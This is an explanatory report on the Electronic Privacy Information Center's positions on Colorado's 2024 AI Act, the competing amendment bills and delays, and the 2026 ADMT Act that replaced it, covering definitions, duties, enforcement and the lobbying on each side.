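# EPIC's position on the Colorado AI Act and its rulemaking

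## The 2024 Colorado law and EPIC's interest in it

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US research and advocacy group, has pressed Colorado since 2024 over the state's law on artificial intelligence in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, an apartment or a loan. EPIC supported the aim of the law, Senate Bill 24-205 (the Colorado AI Act), but wanted stronger terms and opposed efforts to weaken it. In May 2026, before the Act had taken effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189 (the ADMT Act, for "automated decision-making technology"). EPIC now wants the state's Attorney General, who must write rules under the new law, to interpret it broadly.

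EPIC was founded in 1994 and is based in Washington, D.C. According to its *About Us* page, it is a nonprofit with "no clients, no customers, and no shareholders" that litigates, files briefs in federal courts, obtains government records and advises lawmakers. Hiring software and tenant scores concern a privacy group because they use personal data. A company gathers facts about an applicant and a model turns them into a score or recommendation, but the applicant may see neither the facts nor the result. The abusive data practices EPIC opposes include demographic profiling, "data discrimination," mass surveillance and browser tracking. It also argues that people often do not know that an AI system is helping to decide about them.

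The Colorado Privacy Act, the state's general data privacy law, lets residents opt out of profiling used in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The Colorado AI Act required companies to tell people about that right where it applied. EPIC filed comments on the Privacy Act's rules in January 2023, more than a year before the AI Act passed. It cites that work in its July 2026 comments with Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

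Senator Robert Rodriguez, a primary sponsor of the Privacy Act, also sponsored the AI Act. He drafted it in close cooperation with James Maroney, a Connecticut senator whose very similar bill died in spring 2024 under a veto threat. The Colorado bill passed on May 8, the last day of the session. Two days later, EPIC wrote in *Colorado is first state to pass broad AI legislation* (2024) that the bill had "significant weaknesses" but also "important rights and protections."

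### Which systems counted as high-risk

Most of the Act applied only to "high-risk" systems. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), an AI system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one.

The law defined a consequential decision as one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a Colorado resident's access to jobs, schooling, housing, health care, insurance, loans and other financial services, legal help or essential services from the government. The definition covered cost and terms as well as outright refusals, so a higher interest rate could qualify.

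An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. Nobody would have had to show that a tenant score changed a landlord's decision, only that it could have. The definition also covered any AI-generated prediction, recommendation or other content about a person that served as a basis for the decision. A manager's final sign-off would therefore not have exempted a system from the law.

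The Act excluded systems intended for a narrow procedural task. It also excluded systems intended to detect patterns in past decisions, if they were not meant to replace or influence a finished human assessment without enough human review. Everyday technologies on a separate list were excluded unless they played a part in consequential decisions. The list included calculators, spell-checkers, databases, firewalls and chatbots that operate under a policy against discriminatory or harmful content. An AI feature in a spreadsheet would therefore have been high-risk if it ranked job applicants. In *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) note that critics might call such a list redundant, and suggest that the sponsor included it for clarity and to win over stakeholders worried about overbreadth.

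The Colorado AI Act covered any person doing business in the state who developed or deployed a high-risk system. Unlike typical state privacy laws, which apply only to companies above some threshold of revenue or data, it had no such minimum.

### What developers and deployers owed

A developer was a company that built an AI system, or deliberately changed one in a way that created a new and reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. A deployer was a company that used a high-risk system. If a large landlord licensed tenant-screening software from a vendor, the vendor was the developer and the landlord was the deployer. A landlord that reworked the software and introduced a new risk of bias could also have become a developer.

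The vendor had to describe to the landlord the software's foreseeable uses and known harmful ones, summarize the kinds of data used to train it, and disclose its known limits, including risks of discrimination. It also had to explain how it had tested the software and how the landlord should use and monitor it. The vendor had to give the public only a website statement on the types of high-risk systems it offered and how it managed their risks.

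If a developer learned that its deployed software had caused discrimination, or probably had, it had ninety days to alert the Attorney General and every deployer it knew of. Industry groups objected that developers cannot easily find out what happens inside their customers' businesses. Rice and colleagues add that a single biased result may be hard to tell from an unlawful pattern. The final text partly addresses the industry groups' objection, because the ninety days began only when the developer found the problem in its own testing or received a credible report from a deployer.

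The landlord had more to do. It needed a risk management program that named its principles, processes and personnel and was reasonable for the landlord's size and the sensitivity of its data. The benchmarks were the AI risk framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or a comparable framework.

The landlord also had to complete an impact assessment for the system, repeat it at least once a year, and do another within ninety days after a substantial modification became available. Each assessment covered the system's purpose and uses, its inputs and outputs, its performance measures, the monitoring after launch, and any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it. The landlord had to keep these records for three years after it last used the system. The Attorney General could demand them, but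 an outside group such as EPIC could not have obtained them under the state's open records law.

The Act also called for a yearly review of whether the system was causing discrimination, and a deployer that found any had ninety days to notify the Attorney General. Each company could choose its own test, so long as it carried out and documented the assessment. Rice and colleagues contrast this with New York City's Local Law 144, which mandates specific audits and has drawn criticism for relying on undeveloped standards or the wrong metrics. For civil society advocates, the drawback of Colorado's approach was that a company could pick a lenient method and declare its own system fair.

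### Notice, correction and appeal

For a rental applicant, the Act would have worked in two stages. Before the decision, the landlord would have had to tell the applicant that a high-risk system would make the decision or be a substantial factor in it. The notice would have had to state the system's purpose and the nature of the decision, describe the system in plain language, and explain how to contact the landlord and where to find the landlord's public statement about its AI systems.

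The second stage began only if the decision went against the applicant. The landlord then had to state the principal reasons, including how much and in what way the system had contributed, what type of data it had processed, and where the data came from. The applicant could correct wrong personal data, such as an eviction record belonging to someone with the same name, and could appeal the decision.

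The appeal had to allow for human review "if technically feasible." A deployer could refuse an appeal when it was not in the person's best interest, such as when delay might endanger a life. Deployers could also withhold trade secrets from these disclosures, but had to tell the person they were doing so and on what basis.

A lighter rule covered every AI system meant to interact with consumers, whether or not it was high-risk. The company had to tell consumers they were dealing with an AI system, unless that would be obvious to a reasonable person.

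### Reasonable care, and two ways to show it

The law also imposed a general duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, defined as any condition in which use of an AI system results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors an individual or group" on the basis of a protected trait such as age, race, disability, religion or sex. The word "impact" appears to bring in disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on one group, regardless of intent. "Unlawful" ties the definition to existing discrimination law, which Rice and colleagues read as a possible sign that the sponsor meant to clarify civil rights law for AI rather than extend it. The definition did not cover companies testing their own systems for bias or using them to widen an applicant pool for the sake of diversity.

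The Act required reasonable care against "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks. Under this duty of care, liability depended on whether a company behaved sensibly given what it knew and could have foreseen, whereas under a prohibition the discriminatory result would itself be the violation. Rice and colleagues expected enforcers to weigh the circumstances and industry standards when judging a company's conduct. A landlord whose software disfavored disabled applicants could have escaped liability if careful testing would not have revealed the problem. Developers had a still narrower duty, which covered only risks from the "intended and contracted uses" of the system.

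The Act then made reasonable care easier to show. If a company had complied with its section of the law and any rules the Attorney General added, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care. The Attorney General could rebut this presumption with evidence, perhaps complaints pointing to a bias that the company's assessments had missed. The provision is a little circular if read literally, because the section a company had to comply with contains the duty of care itself. Rice and colleagues sensibly read it to mean that a company earned the presumption by meeting the specific documentation, disclosure and governance requirements.

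A company that had broken the law could still avoid liability by proving an affirmative defense. It had to show that it had discovered and cured the violation through user feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or internal review. It also had to otherwise comply with a recognized risk framework. A company relying on the two named standards needed both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 for the defense, although either one could serve as the benchmark for its risk management program. The law set no deadline for the cure and did not define what it involved, which left open whether a company owed anything to the people already turned away.

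### Exemptions and enforcement

The law exempted deployers with fewer than fifty full-time-equivalent employees from the risk program, the impact assessment and the website statement if they did not train the system on their own data, used it as the developer intended, and passed on to consumers any suitable impact assessment the developer had supplied. These deployers still had a duty of care and had to provide the notices, the right to correct data and the appeal.

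The Act also exempted some companies and systems that other regulators already oversaw. It treated insurers as fully compliant if they were subject to a separate Colorado insurance statute and the rules under it. Banks and credit unions got the same treatment if their examiners applied AI requirements that were at least as strict as Colorado's and included regular audits for discrimination. The Act did not apply to systems that a federal agency such as the Food and Drug Administration had approved, or to certain AI-generated health recommendations that were not considered high risk and needed a provider to implement them. It also did not cover systems for the federal government, unless they affected employment or housing decisions. A company that relied on an exemption had to prove that it qualified.

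Only the Attorney General could enforce the Act, by treating a violation as an unfair or deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection law. The Act expressly denied individuals a private right of action (the right to sue over a violation themselves), a gap EPIC pointed out as soon as the bill passed.

A rental applicant who never received the required notice could only complain to the Attorney General and hope the office would bring a case. But because the Act left other claims untouched, an applicant who suspected racial discrimination could still sue under existing civil rights law. The landlord could not have invoked the Act's presumption or its affirmative defense in that suit, since both applied only to cases the Attorney General brought.

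### Timeline

Companies never had to do any of this. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the Act as "never implemented," and the dates show why:

- May 17, 2024: Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, with most duties due to start on February 1, 2026.
- 2025: The legislature moved the start to June 30, 2026, the date given in Briefly's *Strengthen Colorado's AI Act*.
- May 14, 2026: SB 26-189 replaced the Act, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).
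- January 1, 2027: The ADMT Act takes effect, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page.

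## What EPIC wanted kept and changed in the 2024 law

By late 2024, the leading supporters of the Colorado AI Act had agreed to consider revising it before it took effect. On December 10, EPIC and twelve other labor, consumer, civil rights and privacy groups published an open letter naming five parts of the law to keep and five to change. Consumer Reports, another signatory, says the groups worked out the list together that fall and sent it to legislators and the state's AI Task Force. In a short summary, *Advocacy groups call on Colorado lawmakers to strengthen the state’s AI Act* (2024), EPIC highlighted two of the changes: a complete ban on algorithmic discrimination and a right for individuals to sue.

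Ten days later, three business groups, the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, had a draft of their own amendments, *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024). Most of these amendments were contrary to what EPIC wanted.

### The five provisions to keep

The business draft would have narrowed or replaced four of the five provisions that EPIC and its allies wanted to keep.

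| Provision to keep | The Act as passed | The business draft |
|---|---|---|
| Broad definition of covered systems | Any AI output capable of altering a consequential decision | Exempt "preparatory" tasks; limit employment decisions to hiring, promotion, termination and pay |
| Notice to consumers | Before the decision | No change |
| Impact assessments | Every year, and again after a substantial modification | Never more than one a year |
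| Explanation and appeal | Principal reasons for an adverse decision, and human review where feasible | A statement that AI was a substantial factor, and a chance to complain to the Attorney General |
| Rulemaking by the Attorney General | Rules as necessary to implement and enforce the Act | Rules that add no new requirements |

The definition of a high-risk system mattered most, because a company owed the other protections only if its system met it. The definition was already a compromise, since most public interest groups would have preferred to cover any automated system that influences a consequential decision, according to *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, a slide presentation on the legislature's website. The slides also warn that the groups would push for broader definitions if industry reopened them. They list EPIC as a signatory of the letter but do not say who wrote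 the slides, so their more detailed arguments may not all be EPIC's.

Representative Brianna Titone, one of the Act's main sponsors, told CPR News that she knew the policy could be better (*As Colorado refines its law on AI discrimination*, 2024). The sponsors had to balance the Act's benefits against opposition from technology companies that wanted less regulation.

The business groups argued that if the Attorney General could use rulemaking to add duties the statute did not contain, the legislature would have handed over open-ended power to make law, which Colorado's constitutional nondelegation doctrine may forbid. The Act's text raised this question because it tied the presumption of reasonable care to "any additional requirements" in the Attorney General's rules. The letter's signatories described the power more narrowly, as authority to interpret and clarify the law.

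### A ban instead of a duty of care

The Act's central obligation was that developers and deployers use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The first change the groups wanted was a ban on selling or using discriminatory AI decision systems. Under a ban, a landlord that used biased screening software and the vendor that sold it would both be liable, however carefully they had tested it.

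EPIC had taken this position six months earlier. In *AI Legislation Scorecard*, EPIC's checklist for judging AI bills, Williams (2024) calls for a prohibition and adds that "a duty of care alone is not sufficient." She does not explain why, but the coalition does in its slides. It says that American law generally prohibits discrimination whether or not the person responsible took care to avoid it, and that the Supreme Court decided about fifty years ago that discrimination does not require intent. It argues that a softer standard for software would suggest that AI deserves more lenient treatment, even though one biased system could affect thousands or millions of people.

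This argument is stronger on principle than on practical effect, because a rejected tenant could still have sued the landlord under civil rights law, which has a stricter standard. A ban would have mattered more in the Attorney General's own cases and for vendors, whose duty of care was narrower.

The business groups also appealed to existing discrimination law but drew the opposite conclusion. They considered "unlawful differential treatment or impact" potentially vague, so they wanted to define algorithmic discrimination as a violation of state or federal anti-discrimination statutes. Companies would then face one body of law on what counts as discrimination. The request is reasonable and perhaps modest, since "unlawful" already referred to those statutes.

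Their other edits went much further and would have made developers responsible only for known risks. They argued that developers cannot predict everything customers will do with a product. That objection is fair when a client misuses a vendor's software, but a known-risk standard also rewards vendors for testing less, since they aren't responsible for risks they don't find.

Both sides wanted to remove the rebuttable presumption. The letter's signatories thought it helped companies escape accountability. The business groups wanted a firmer rule in its place, under which a company that met the statute's requirements would be "deemed" to have used reasonable care and the Attorney General could no longer prove otherwise. They had borrowed existing law's definition of discrimination but not its strict liability.

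### Notices that explain and tests that reach further

The groups' second proposed change was to require more detail in notices. The Act required a plain-language description of the system, which a company could have satisfied with a sentence or two. According to the slides, the coalition wanted the description to state which personal characteristics the system measures, how it measures them and why they are relevant to the decision, and to link to the latest impact assessment results. A job applicant with a disability that affects speech could then learn that a video interview scored speech patterns and ask for another format.

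The groups wanted explanations of adverse decisions to be "actionable." The slides cite Minnesota's privacy law, which entitles people to know what they could have done to get a different result and what they could do next time. The groups also wanted to bar companies from using any system whose decisions the companies could not explain in this way.

The third change would have widened impact assessments. Under the Act, deployers had to look for discrimination risks. The letter's signatories also wanted them to test a tool's validity, meaning whether it measures what it is supposed to measure, and whether it risks breaking consumer protection, labor or other laws. A personality test might reject good candidates at random without showing bias against any protected group.

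The business groups worried about exposing sensitive information, so they proposed letting companies withhold anything "confidential or proprietary" as well as trade secrets, since some valuable information falls outside the legal definition of a trade secret. This conflicted with EPIC's Scorecard, in which Williams accepts an exemption for trade secrets but rejects broader terms such as "proprietary" and "confidential." The slides add that vendors already give prospective clients the information the coalition wanted in consumer notices. If so, the argument for keeping it from applicants is weaker, although clients, unlike applicants, may have signed confidentiality agreements.

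### How a company could put itself outside the law

Fourth, the groups wanted to close what they called the Act's "many loopholes." For example, the Act excluded systems intended to perform a "narrow procedural task" but did not define the phrase. It excluded spreadsheets and other everyday technologies only when they played no substantial part in consequential decisions, but it attached no such condition to the exclusion for procedural tasks.

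Suppose an employer buys software that ranks 2,000 résumés, and a recruiter reads the top fifty. The employer decides that the system is not high-risk because it merely sorts files and a person does the hiring. The employer therefore sends no notices, does no impact assessment and offers no appeals. The other 1,950 applicants never hear about the software, so they don't know to complain to the Attorney General, who has no particular reason to ask for the employer's records.

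The employer would probably be wrong, because a ranking is a recommendation about a person, and the Act expressly covered recommendations that served as a basis for a decision. The exclusion also has legitimate uses, such as for software that converts résumés to a single file format. But the employer first decides in private whether the exclusion applies, and that decision may never be reviewed.

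Consumer Reports' *What You Need to Know About Colorado’s AI Law* calls this phrase a loophole that should be closed. EPIC (2025) made a broader point in its testimony on a similar Connecticut bill, asking lawmakers to tighten the definitions of "substantial factor" and "high-risk" so that companies could not "self-select out" of the law. It also wanted to remove the bill's exception to the right of appeal. Colorado's version of the exception let a company refuse an appeal that was not in the consumer's best interest, and in its slides, the coalition asks why the company should decide that.

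The coalition's best evidence came from New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which covers only tools that effectively replace or dominate human judgment. An employer can claim the law doesn't apply by saying that the tool's score was one factor among many. The slides cite a study by academic and public interest researchers, who found that companies had almost totally ignored the law. Colorado's definition was already broader than New York's, so the study supports the argument against narrowing the Act more than it shows that the Act would have failed as written.

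The edits in an unsigned, marked-up copy of the Act on the Colorado General Assembly's website would have narrowed the law considerably. They limited high-risk systems to those specifically designed, or intentionally and substantially modified, to make consequential decisions. They also treated an AI output as a substantial factor only if it altered the outcome, whereas the Act required only that it could.

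The argument for this approach is that companies should be responsible for what they can control. A company that sells a general-purpose writing assistant cannot tell which customers will use it to screen tenants. The marked-up text would have made each company responsible only for the risk it introduced and the information it held. An employer that used a general tool for hiring could still have made it high-risk by changing its purpose, and would then have had a deployer's duties.

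This would have made the law harder to enforce. To show that a score altered a decision, the Attorney General would need to know what the recruiter would have decided without it. Only the employer is likely to have that evidence, and recruiters themselves may not know.

### Who could take a company to court

The letter's fifth change would have let consumers and local district attorneys sue, as well as the Attorney General. According to the slides, the coalition proposed deleting the word "exclusive" and the clause denying private suits, so that the state's ordinary consumer protection law would apply. An applicant who never got a notice could then sue without waiting for the Attorney General to act, and a district attorney could bring a case that mattered locally but was too small for the state.

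The slides describe privacy laws across the country as "woefully underenforced" but give no figures. StateScoop reports that many data privacy experts consider private lawsuits the most effective deterrent, while business interests typically oppose them. In June 2024, Vermont's governor vetoed a privacy bill that he said would have created hostility toward businesses.

Colorado's business groups proposed that the Attorney General collect complaints about adverse decisions and use them to spot patterns across companies and industries. That could be a sensible way to direct a small office's investigations, but the draft offered it as a replacement for the right to appeal, so the person who complained might get nothing.

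The business groups also wanted a right to cure, which would require the Attorney General to notify a company of a violation and give it ninety days to fix the problem before suing. The groups argued that a new and technical law should encourage compliance, not punish companies that had tried in good faith to follow it.

Williams would allow a cure only for violations that a company finds through its own testing or processes, not for those that emerge from an investigation or a consumer complaint. Otherwise, a company can wait to fix a violation until someone catches it. The Act's existing affirmative defense was fairly close to this position, since it mostly rewarded companies for finding their own violations. But the letter EPIC signed called for eliminating "unnecessary and overbroad" defenses, so EPIC may have endorsed something stricter than its own checklist on this point.

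Neither side offered much data. The business draft gives a reason for each amendment but no compliance costs and no example of a company subject to conflicting rules. The main disagreement was over whether companies can decide for themselves if the law applies to them. The coalition had better evidence on this question because the New York study was directly relevant.

### What EPIC asks of every state

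The letter covered only part of what EPIC wanted. On June 25, 2024, less than two months after Colorado's bill passed, EPIC released the Scorecard, a rubric for judging state and federal bills (EPIC, 2024). It includes the letter's main demands: a ban on algorithmic discrimination, coverage of systems that are not the "controlling" factor in a decision, and a private right of action.

Several of its other standards were well beyond the Colorado Act:

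- Independent auditors would check systems, and companies would send the results to the enforcement authority without waiting for a request. Colorado let companies assess themselves.
- A deployer that found signs of bias would have to pause the system until it could reduce the problem, or retire the system if it could not.
- People could opt out and get a human decision without being worse off for it.
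- The law would ban some uses outright, including emotion recognition and social scoring.

The letter's five proposed changes included none of these four. The signatories asked for fixes to a law Colorado had already passed, and unions, disability advocates and consumer groups all had to agree on them.

Within weeks, EPIC made the same core demands in other states. In January 2025, EPIC (2025) urged a bipartisan group of more than 200 state lawmakers to ban algorithmic discrimination, avoid definitions with loopholes and let individuals sue. In Connecticut in February, it again called for the ban and for private lawsuits. In Maryland, EPIC (2025) criticized the weak definitions in a bill based on Virginia's, but supported the bill with amendments its sponsor had proposed.

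### The Attorney General's 2024 comment docket

While the two camps lobbied the legislature, the Attorney General was preparing to write rules. According to its notice *Colorado Anti-Discrimination in AI law* (2024), the office accepted informal comments from September 17 to December 30, 2024, and promised to post them online.

In *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for Colorado’s Anti-Discrimination in AI Act*, the Colorado Department of Law, which the Attorney General heads, asked about many of the same disputes. It asked whether "substantial factor" was clear enough, what more a company should do to earn the presumption of reasonable care, and what benefits and burdens came with appeals. The department wanted rules that protected consumers without unduly burdening innovation, and that fit with the laws of other states and countries.

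BSA (2024), a software trade group, filed comments on December 26. Its members include Microsoft, Salesforce and Workday, according to a letter BSA wrote about the bill. No filing by EPIC has come to light. In a footnote about EPIC's earlier Colorado work in their 2026 comments, EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay cited EPIC's 2023 comments on the Privacy Act rules and its testimony on strengthening the AI Act, but no 2024 submission to the Attorney General. This is only weak evidence that EPIC didn't file one, because the footnote may not list everything. The December 10 letter fell within the comment period, but the groups addressed it to legislators and the task force.

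EPIC had a plausible reason to concentrate on the legislature. The Attorney General could clarify "narrow procedural task" by rule but could not give individuals a right to sue that the statute expressly denied them. But the department had said it also welcomed suggestions for amending the law, so EPIC could have made the same case to the department.

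## EPIC's response to the delay and replacement of the law

Senator Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 25-318, the sponsors' first attempt to revise the Colorado AI Act, on April 28, 2025, and asked a Senate committee to kill it on May 5. The bill would have narrowed the Act's scope and eased compliance, according to Colorado Capitol Watch's bill-tracking page *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025). For example, the right to appeal would no longer have covered "time-limited" or "competitive" decisions (Colorado General Assembly, *SB25-318*, 2025), and landlords and employers could have argued that most of their decisions were both.

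The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) lists no witness in favor of the bill. The Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed it, TechNet and the state's bankers wanted amendments, and the AFL-CIO was neutral. Nobody from EPIC appears in the record, and no EPIC statement on the bill has been found.

### The case for more time

At the same hearing, Attorney General Phil Weiser called the bill inadequate and recommended postponing the 2024 law by a year if legislators could not fix it before the session ended (Weiser, 2025, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*). He said the Act had moved through the legislature too quickly and that Colorado risked a competitive disadvantage if it went ahead while other states were still working out their approach.

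He objected mainly to the duties on deployers. More and more ordinary software uses AI, so the Act would reach many organizations that were unprepared for impact assessments. He suggested that deployers might only have to disclose that they use AI in consequential decisions, while developers did the assessments and startups were exempt. He also warned that policing so many deployers would be a "massive enforcement challenge" for his department.

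That warning supports EPIC's argument for private lawsuits at least as well as it supports a delay, because the department would not have to police every landlord if tenants could sue. But lawsuits would not have helped a school district that did not know how to assess its software.

Governor Polis, Weiser, Denver's mayor and three members of Congress wrote to the legislature that day asking for a delay until January 2027. MLex's *Colorado AG, governor, Denver mayor, federal lawmakers urge delaying AI Act* (2025) reports that they argued more time for consultation would produce a better-crafted law. Polis also worried about high costs for businesses and state and local government, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025).

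Polis and Weiser disagreed about whether states should regulate AI at all. Polis supported a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation, which EPIC later held against him. The Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser co-leads 40 bipartisan AGs urging Congress* (2025) recounts that Weiser co-led a letter from forty attorneys general opposing the moratorium. His request for a delay is therefore hard to dismiss as hostility to state AI law.

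### Two bills in the August special session

Polis called a special session for August 2025, partly so that legislators would revisit the Act. Two bills soon competed to replace it.

EPIC backed Rodriguez's Senate Bill 25B-004, the AI Sunshine Act. EPIC (2025) said the bill would pare the law down to "only the most important individual rights": to know when a company uses an algorithmic system in a consequential decision, to get an explanation, and to see and correct inaccurate data. EPIC also said that public interest and labor groups had negotiated the bill with schools, hospitals, banks and small businesses. Kara Williams, the EPIC law fellow who wrote its Scorecard, testified for the bill on August 21. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) lists her as representing herself, but EPIC presented the testimony as its own work.

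The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado Artificial Intelligence Sunshine Act*, as introduced, imposed no duty of care and did not require risk management programs or appeals. Its requirements for explanations, however, were stricter than those in the 2024 law. Within thirty days of using a system, a deployer had to give each affected person a list of the twenty personal characteristics that had most influenced the output. The bill also made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable when use of a system led to a violation of law, so a victim could collect the full amount from either. A developer could avoid this liability by proving that the deployer had misused the system and that the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse.

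The bill imposed fewer duties than the 2024 law, but the nonpartisan Colorado Legislative Council Staff wrote in its *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025) that the bill defined covered systems more broadly. The staff expected it to affect at least nineteen state computer systems and to cost the state at least $4.4 million in the first year and $7.1 million in the next. The probation system alone would have had to send disclosures to about 71,000 people a year. Rodriguez then accepted amendments that narrowed the definition and let public bodies direct people to request much of the information under open records law.

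Brittany Morris Saunders, head of the Colorado Technology Association, called the list of twenty characteristics "technically infeasible," according to The Sum and Substance's *Special session opens with legislators advancing competing AI bills* (2025). Her objection has some merit for complex models, because many inputs interact and ranking their influence may produce little more than an estimate. The consumer and labor groups replied that a decision could not be transparent without such a list.

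The business groups preferred House Bill 25B-1008. EPIC's senior counsel, Calli Schroeder, testified against the bill, which EPIC said "merely reiterates existing law." EPIC read the bill as confirming only that discrimination law still applied to companies using AI and that they could not lie to customers about using it.

This was a slight exaggeration. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25B-1008* (2025) would have required some chatbots to identify themselves on request. A system that communicated with consumers to provide or deny housing, jobs or loans would have had to identify itself at the start and name its developer. The bill also stated that people could bring civil rights complaints against developers, and it required companies that sold AI to public bodies to cover the costs of their own violations. But EPIC was right about the decisions it cared about most. Tenant-screening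 software usually doesn't communicate with applicants, so a rejected applicant would have learned nothing under the bill.

Representative William Lindstedt, a sponsor of the House bill, called the 2024 law a heavy-handed model, especially for deployers, and pointed out that no other state had followed it. An official from Polis's economic development office said the House bill would protect Coloradans while letting businesses thrive. In Colorado Politics' *New AI bill in Colorado would mandate disclosure of 'non-human' nature* (2025), the software developer Jon Nordmark says the 2024 law would have made small companies produce large volumes of documentation and explain complex systems in plain language. The House bill was appealing because companies would answer for actual harm under laws they already knew, but people can seldom use those laws against software they have never heard of.

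### How both bills became delays

Neither approach had enough votes to pass. On August 22, a House committee amended HB 25B-1008 so that it would only postpone the 2024 law until October 2026 (Wilson, 2025, *Amended AI bill proposes to delay implementation of 2024 law*). Lindstedt said a special session was too short for the subject. His co-sponsor, Michael Carter, who also sat on the Aurora school board, said the city's schools expected to pay $1.5 million to comply with the 2024 law.

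By August 25, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) had also been reduced to little more than replacing "February 1, 2026" with "June 30, 2026" throughout the Act. EPIC's statement, dated the same day, still describes the bill as a set of three rights, so it may have been out of date when it appeared. Polis signed the delay on August 28, according to Plural's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025).

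EPIC did not say whether it would accept a short delay. It grouped delay with repeal and weakening as goals of "intense lobbying efforts," and in the headline of its statement it urged legislators to retain the law's protections. Representative Titone, who sponsored the Sunshine Act in the House, was willing to wait until May 2026. She opposed the October date, arguing that negotiators with too much slack would "cut the rope and run away." Nothing suggests that EPIC shared this view of the negotiations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has called the 2024 law "limited but crucial" and praised the advocates who worked to protect it, but those comments don't address a date either.

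### Whether the slimmer bill fits EPIC's earlier demands

Eight months before the special session, EPIC had signed a letter asking Colorado to strengthen the Act. The Sunshine Act met some of the letter's requests. It required more detailed notices and explanations, and it dropped the exclusion for a "narrow procedural task" along with the presumption and defenses that the signatories disliked. It also required developers to analyze whether their systems might violate consumer protection law as well as discrimination law, which was close to the wider assessments the letter requested.

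EPIC gave up a lot in exchange. The bill had neither impact assessments by deployers nor a right to appeal, both of which were on the letter's list of provisions to keep. It also denied individuals a private right of action and did not ban discriminatory systems, although joint liability would have put more pressure on vendors than their duty of care did.

The bill was a sensible fallback, since the alternative was to lose nearly everything in the 2024 law. EPIC's allies acknowledged this. The ACLU of Colorado's *Coloradans Announce AI Sunshine Act to Protect Communities from Tech Discrimination* describes the bill's terms as "bare minimum protections" and quotes David Seligman of the legal group Towards Justice saying that it was "not the final word." EPIC's support for the bill is harder to reconcile with its Scorecard, which calls for independent audits. A list of twenty characteristics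 can reveal an error in one person's file, but only testing the tool can show whether it rejects disabled applicants more often than others.

### What SB 26-189 changed

After the special session, legislators had until June 2026 to agree on a replacement. Polis had already convened a second working group in the summer of 2025, which met in private after an earlier task force had argued in public without result. In March 2026 the group produced a framework that all its members signed, including unions, consumer groups and business associations, according to The Sum and Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026). The framework became the basis of SB 26-189, the ADMT Act. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that legislators introduced the bill on May 1, the Senate passed it 34–1 and the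 House 57–6, and Polis signed it on May 14.

EPIC reported that day in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the bill removed the duty of care, risk management programs, impact assessments, and reports to the Attorney General. The remaining requirements were mostly disclosure, plus what EPIC called "limited rights" to correct personal information and to get human review in some cases. For deployers, this was close to what Weiser had suggested a year earlier, but he had wanted developers to take over the assessments, which the new law does not require.

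The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when the output of an automated system "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, whereas under the 2024 law it only had to be capable of affecting it. Legal services are no longer covered. But the bill is stricter about narrow procedural tasks, which it still excludes unless they generate a prediction about a person or materially influence the decision. EPIC and its allies had asked for the old exclusion to be closed.

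EPIC complained that the law exempts many industries likely to use these systems. The complaint is most persuasive for health care, because hospitals, health plans and other organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are largely exempt except when they make employment decisions. They owe patients a general notice, and somewhat more if software helps decide who gets financial assistance. Insurers keep an exemption much like the one they had under the 2024 Act. Lenders, however, can rely on the notices they already send under federal credit law only if those notices also meet Colorado's requirements, and the new law has no general exemption for small deployers.

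EPIC also complained that only the Attorney General can enforce the law, which was equally true of the 2024 Act. The replacement added a right to cure, which EPIC's statement does not mention. Until 2030, the Attorney General must give a company sixty days to fix a violation before suing, if he considers a cure possible and the violation was neither knowing nor repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it needed less than half of one full-time employee. That is very little for a law covering employers, landlords and lenders across the state, and it strengthens EPIC's case for private lawsuits.

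### The case for the replacement

Nobody testified against SB 26-189 at its first hearing. Berrick Abramson, who ran the working group, said every substantive part was a significant compromise. Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce said the bill balanced the interests of businesses and consumers and would keep companies in the state. Business leaders blamed the 2024 law for the departure of the software company Palantir. Hospitals, educators and advocates for low-income and disabled people also supported the bill because they found the new framework more workable.

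Rodriguez had changed his mind about how much a first law could do. He told reporters that the 2024 Act was "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been ahead of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). At the hearing, he described the disclosures as a first step that no other state had taken.

The breadth of this coalition counts in the bill's favor, because critics of the 2024 Act had kept it from ever protecting anyone. But some supporters shared EPIC's concerns. Union witnesses wanted to remove the right to cure, a researcher from the Data & Society institute asked for annual audits, and Jed Brown, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, wanted the bill to allow private lawsuits because he expected more violations than the Attorney General could handle. Industry witnesses wanted a permanent right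 to cure and shorter disclosures.

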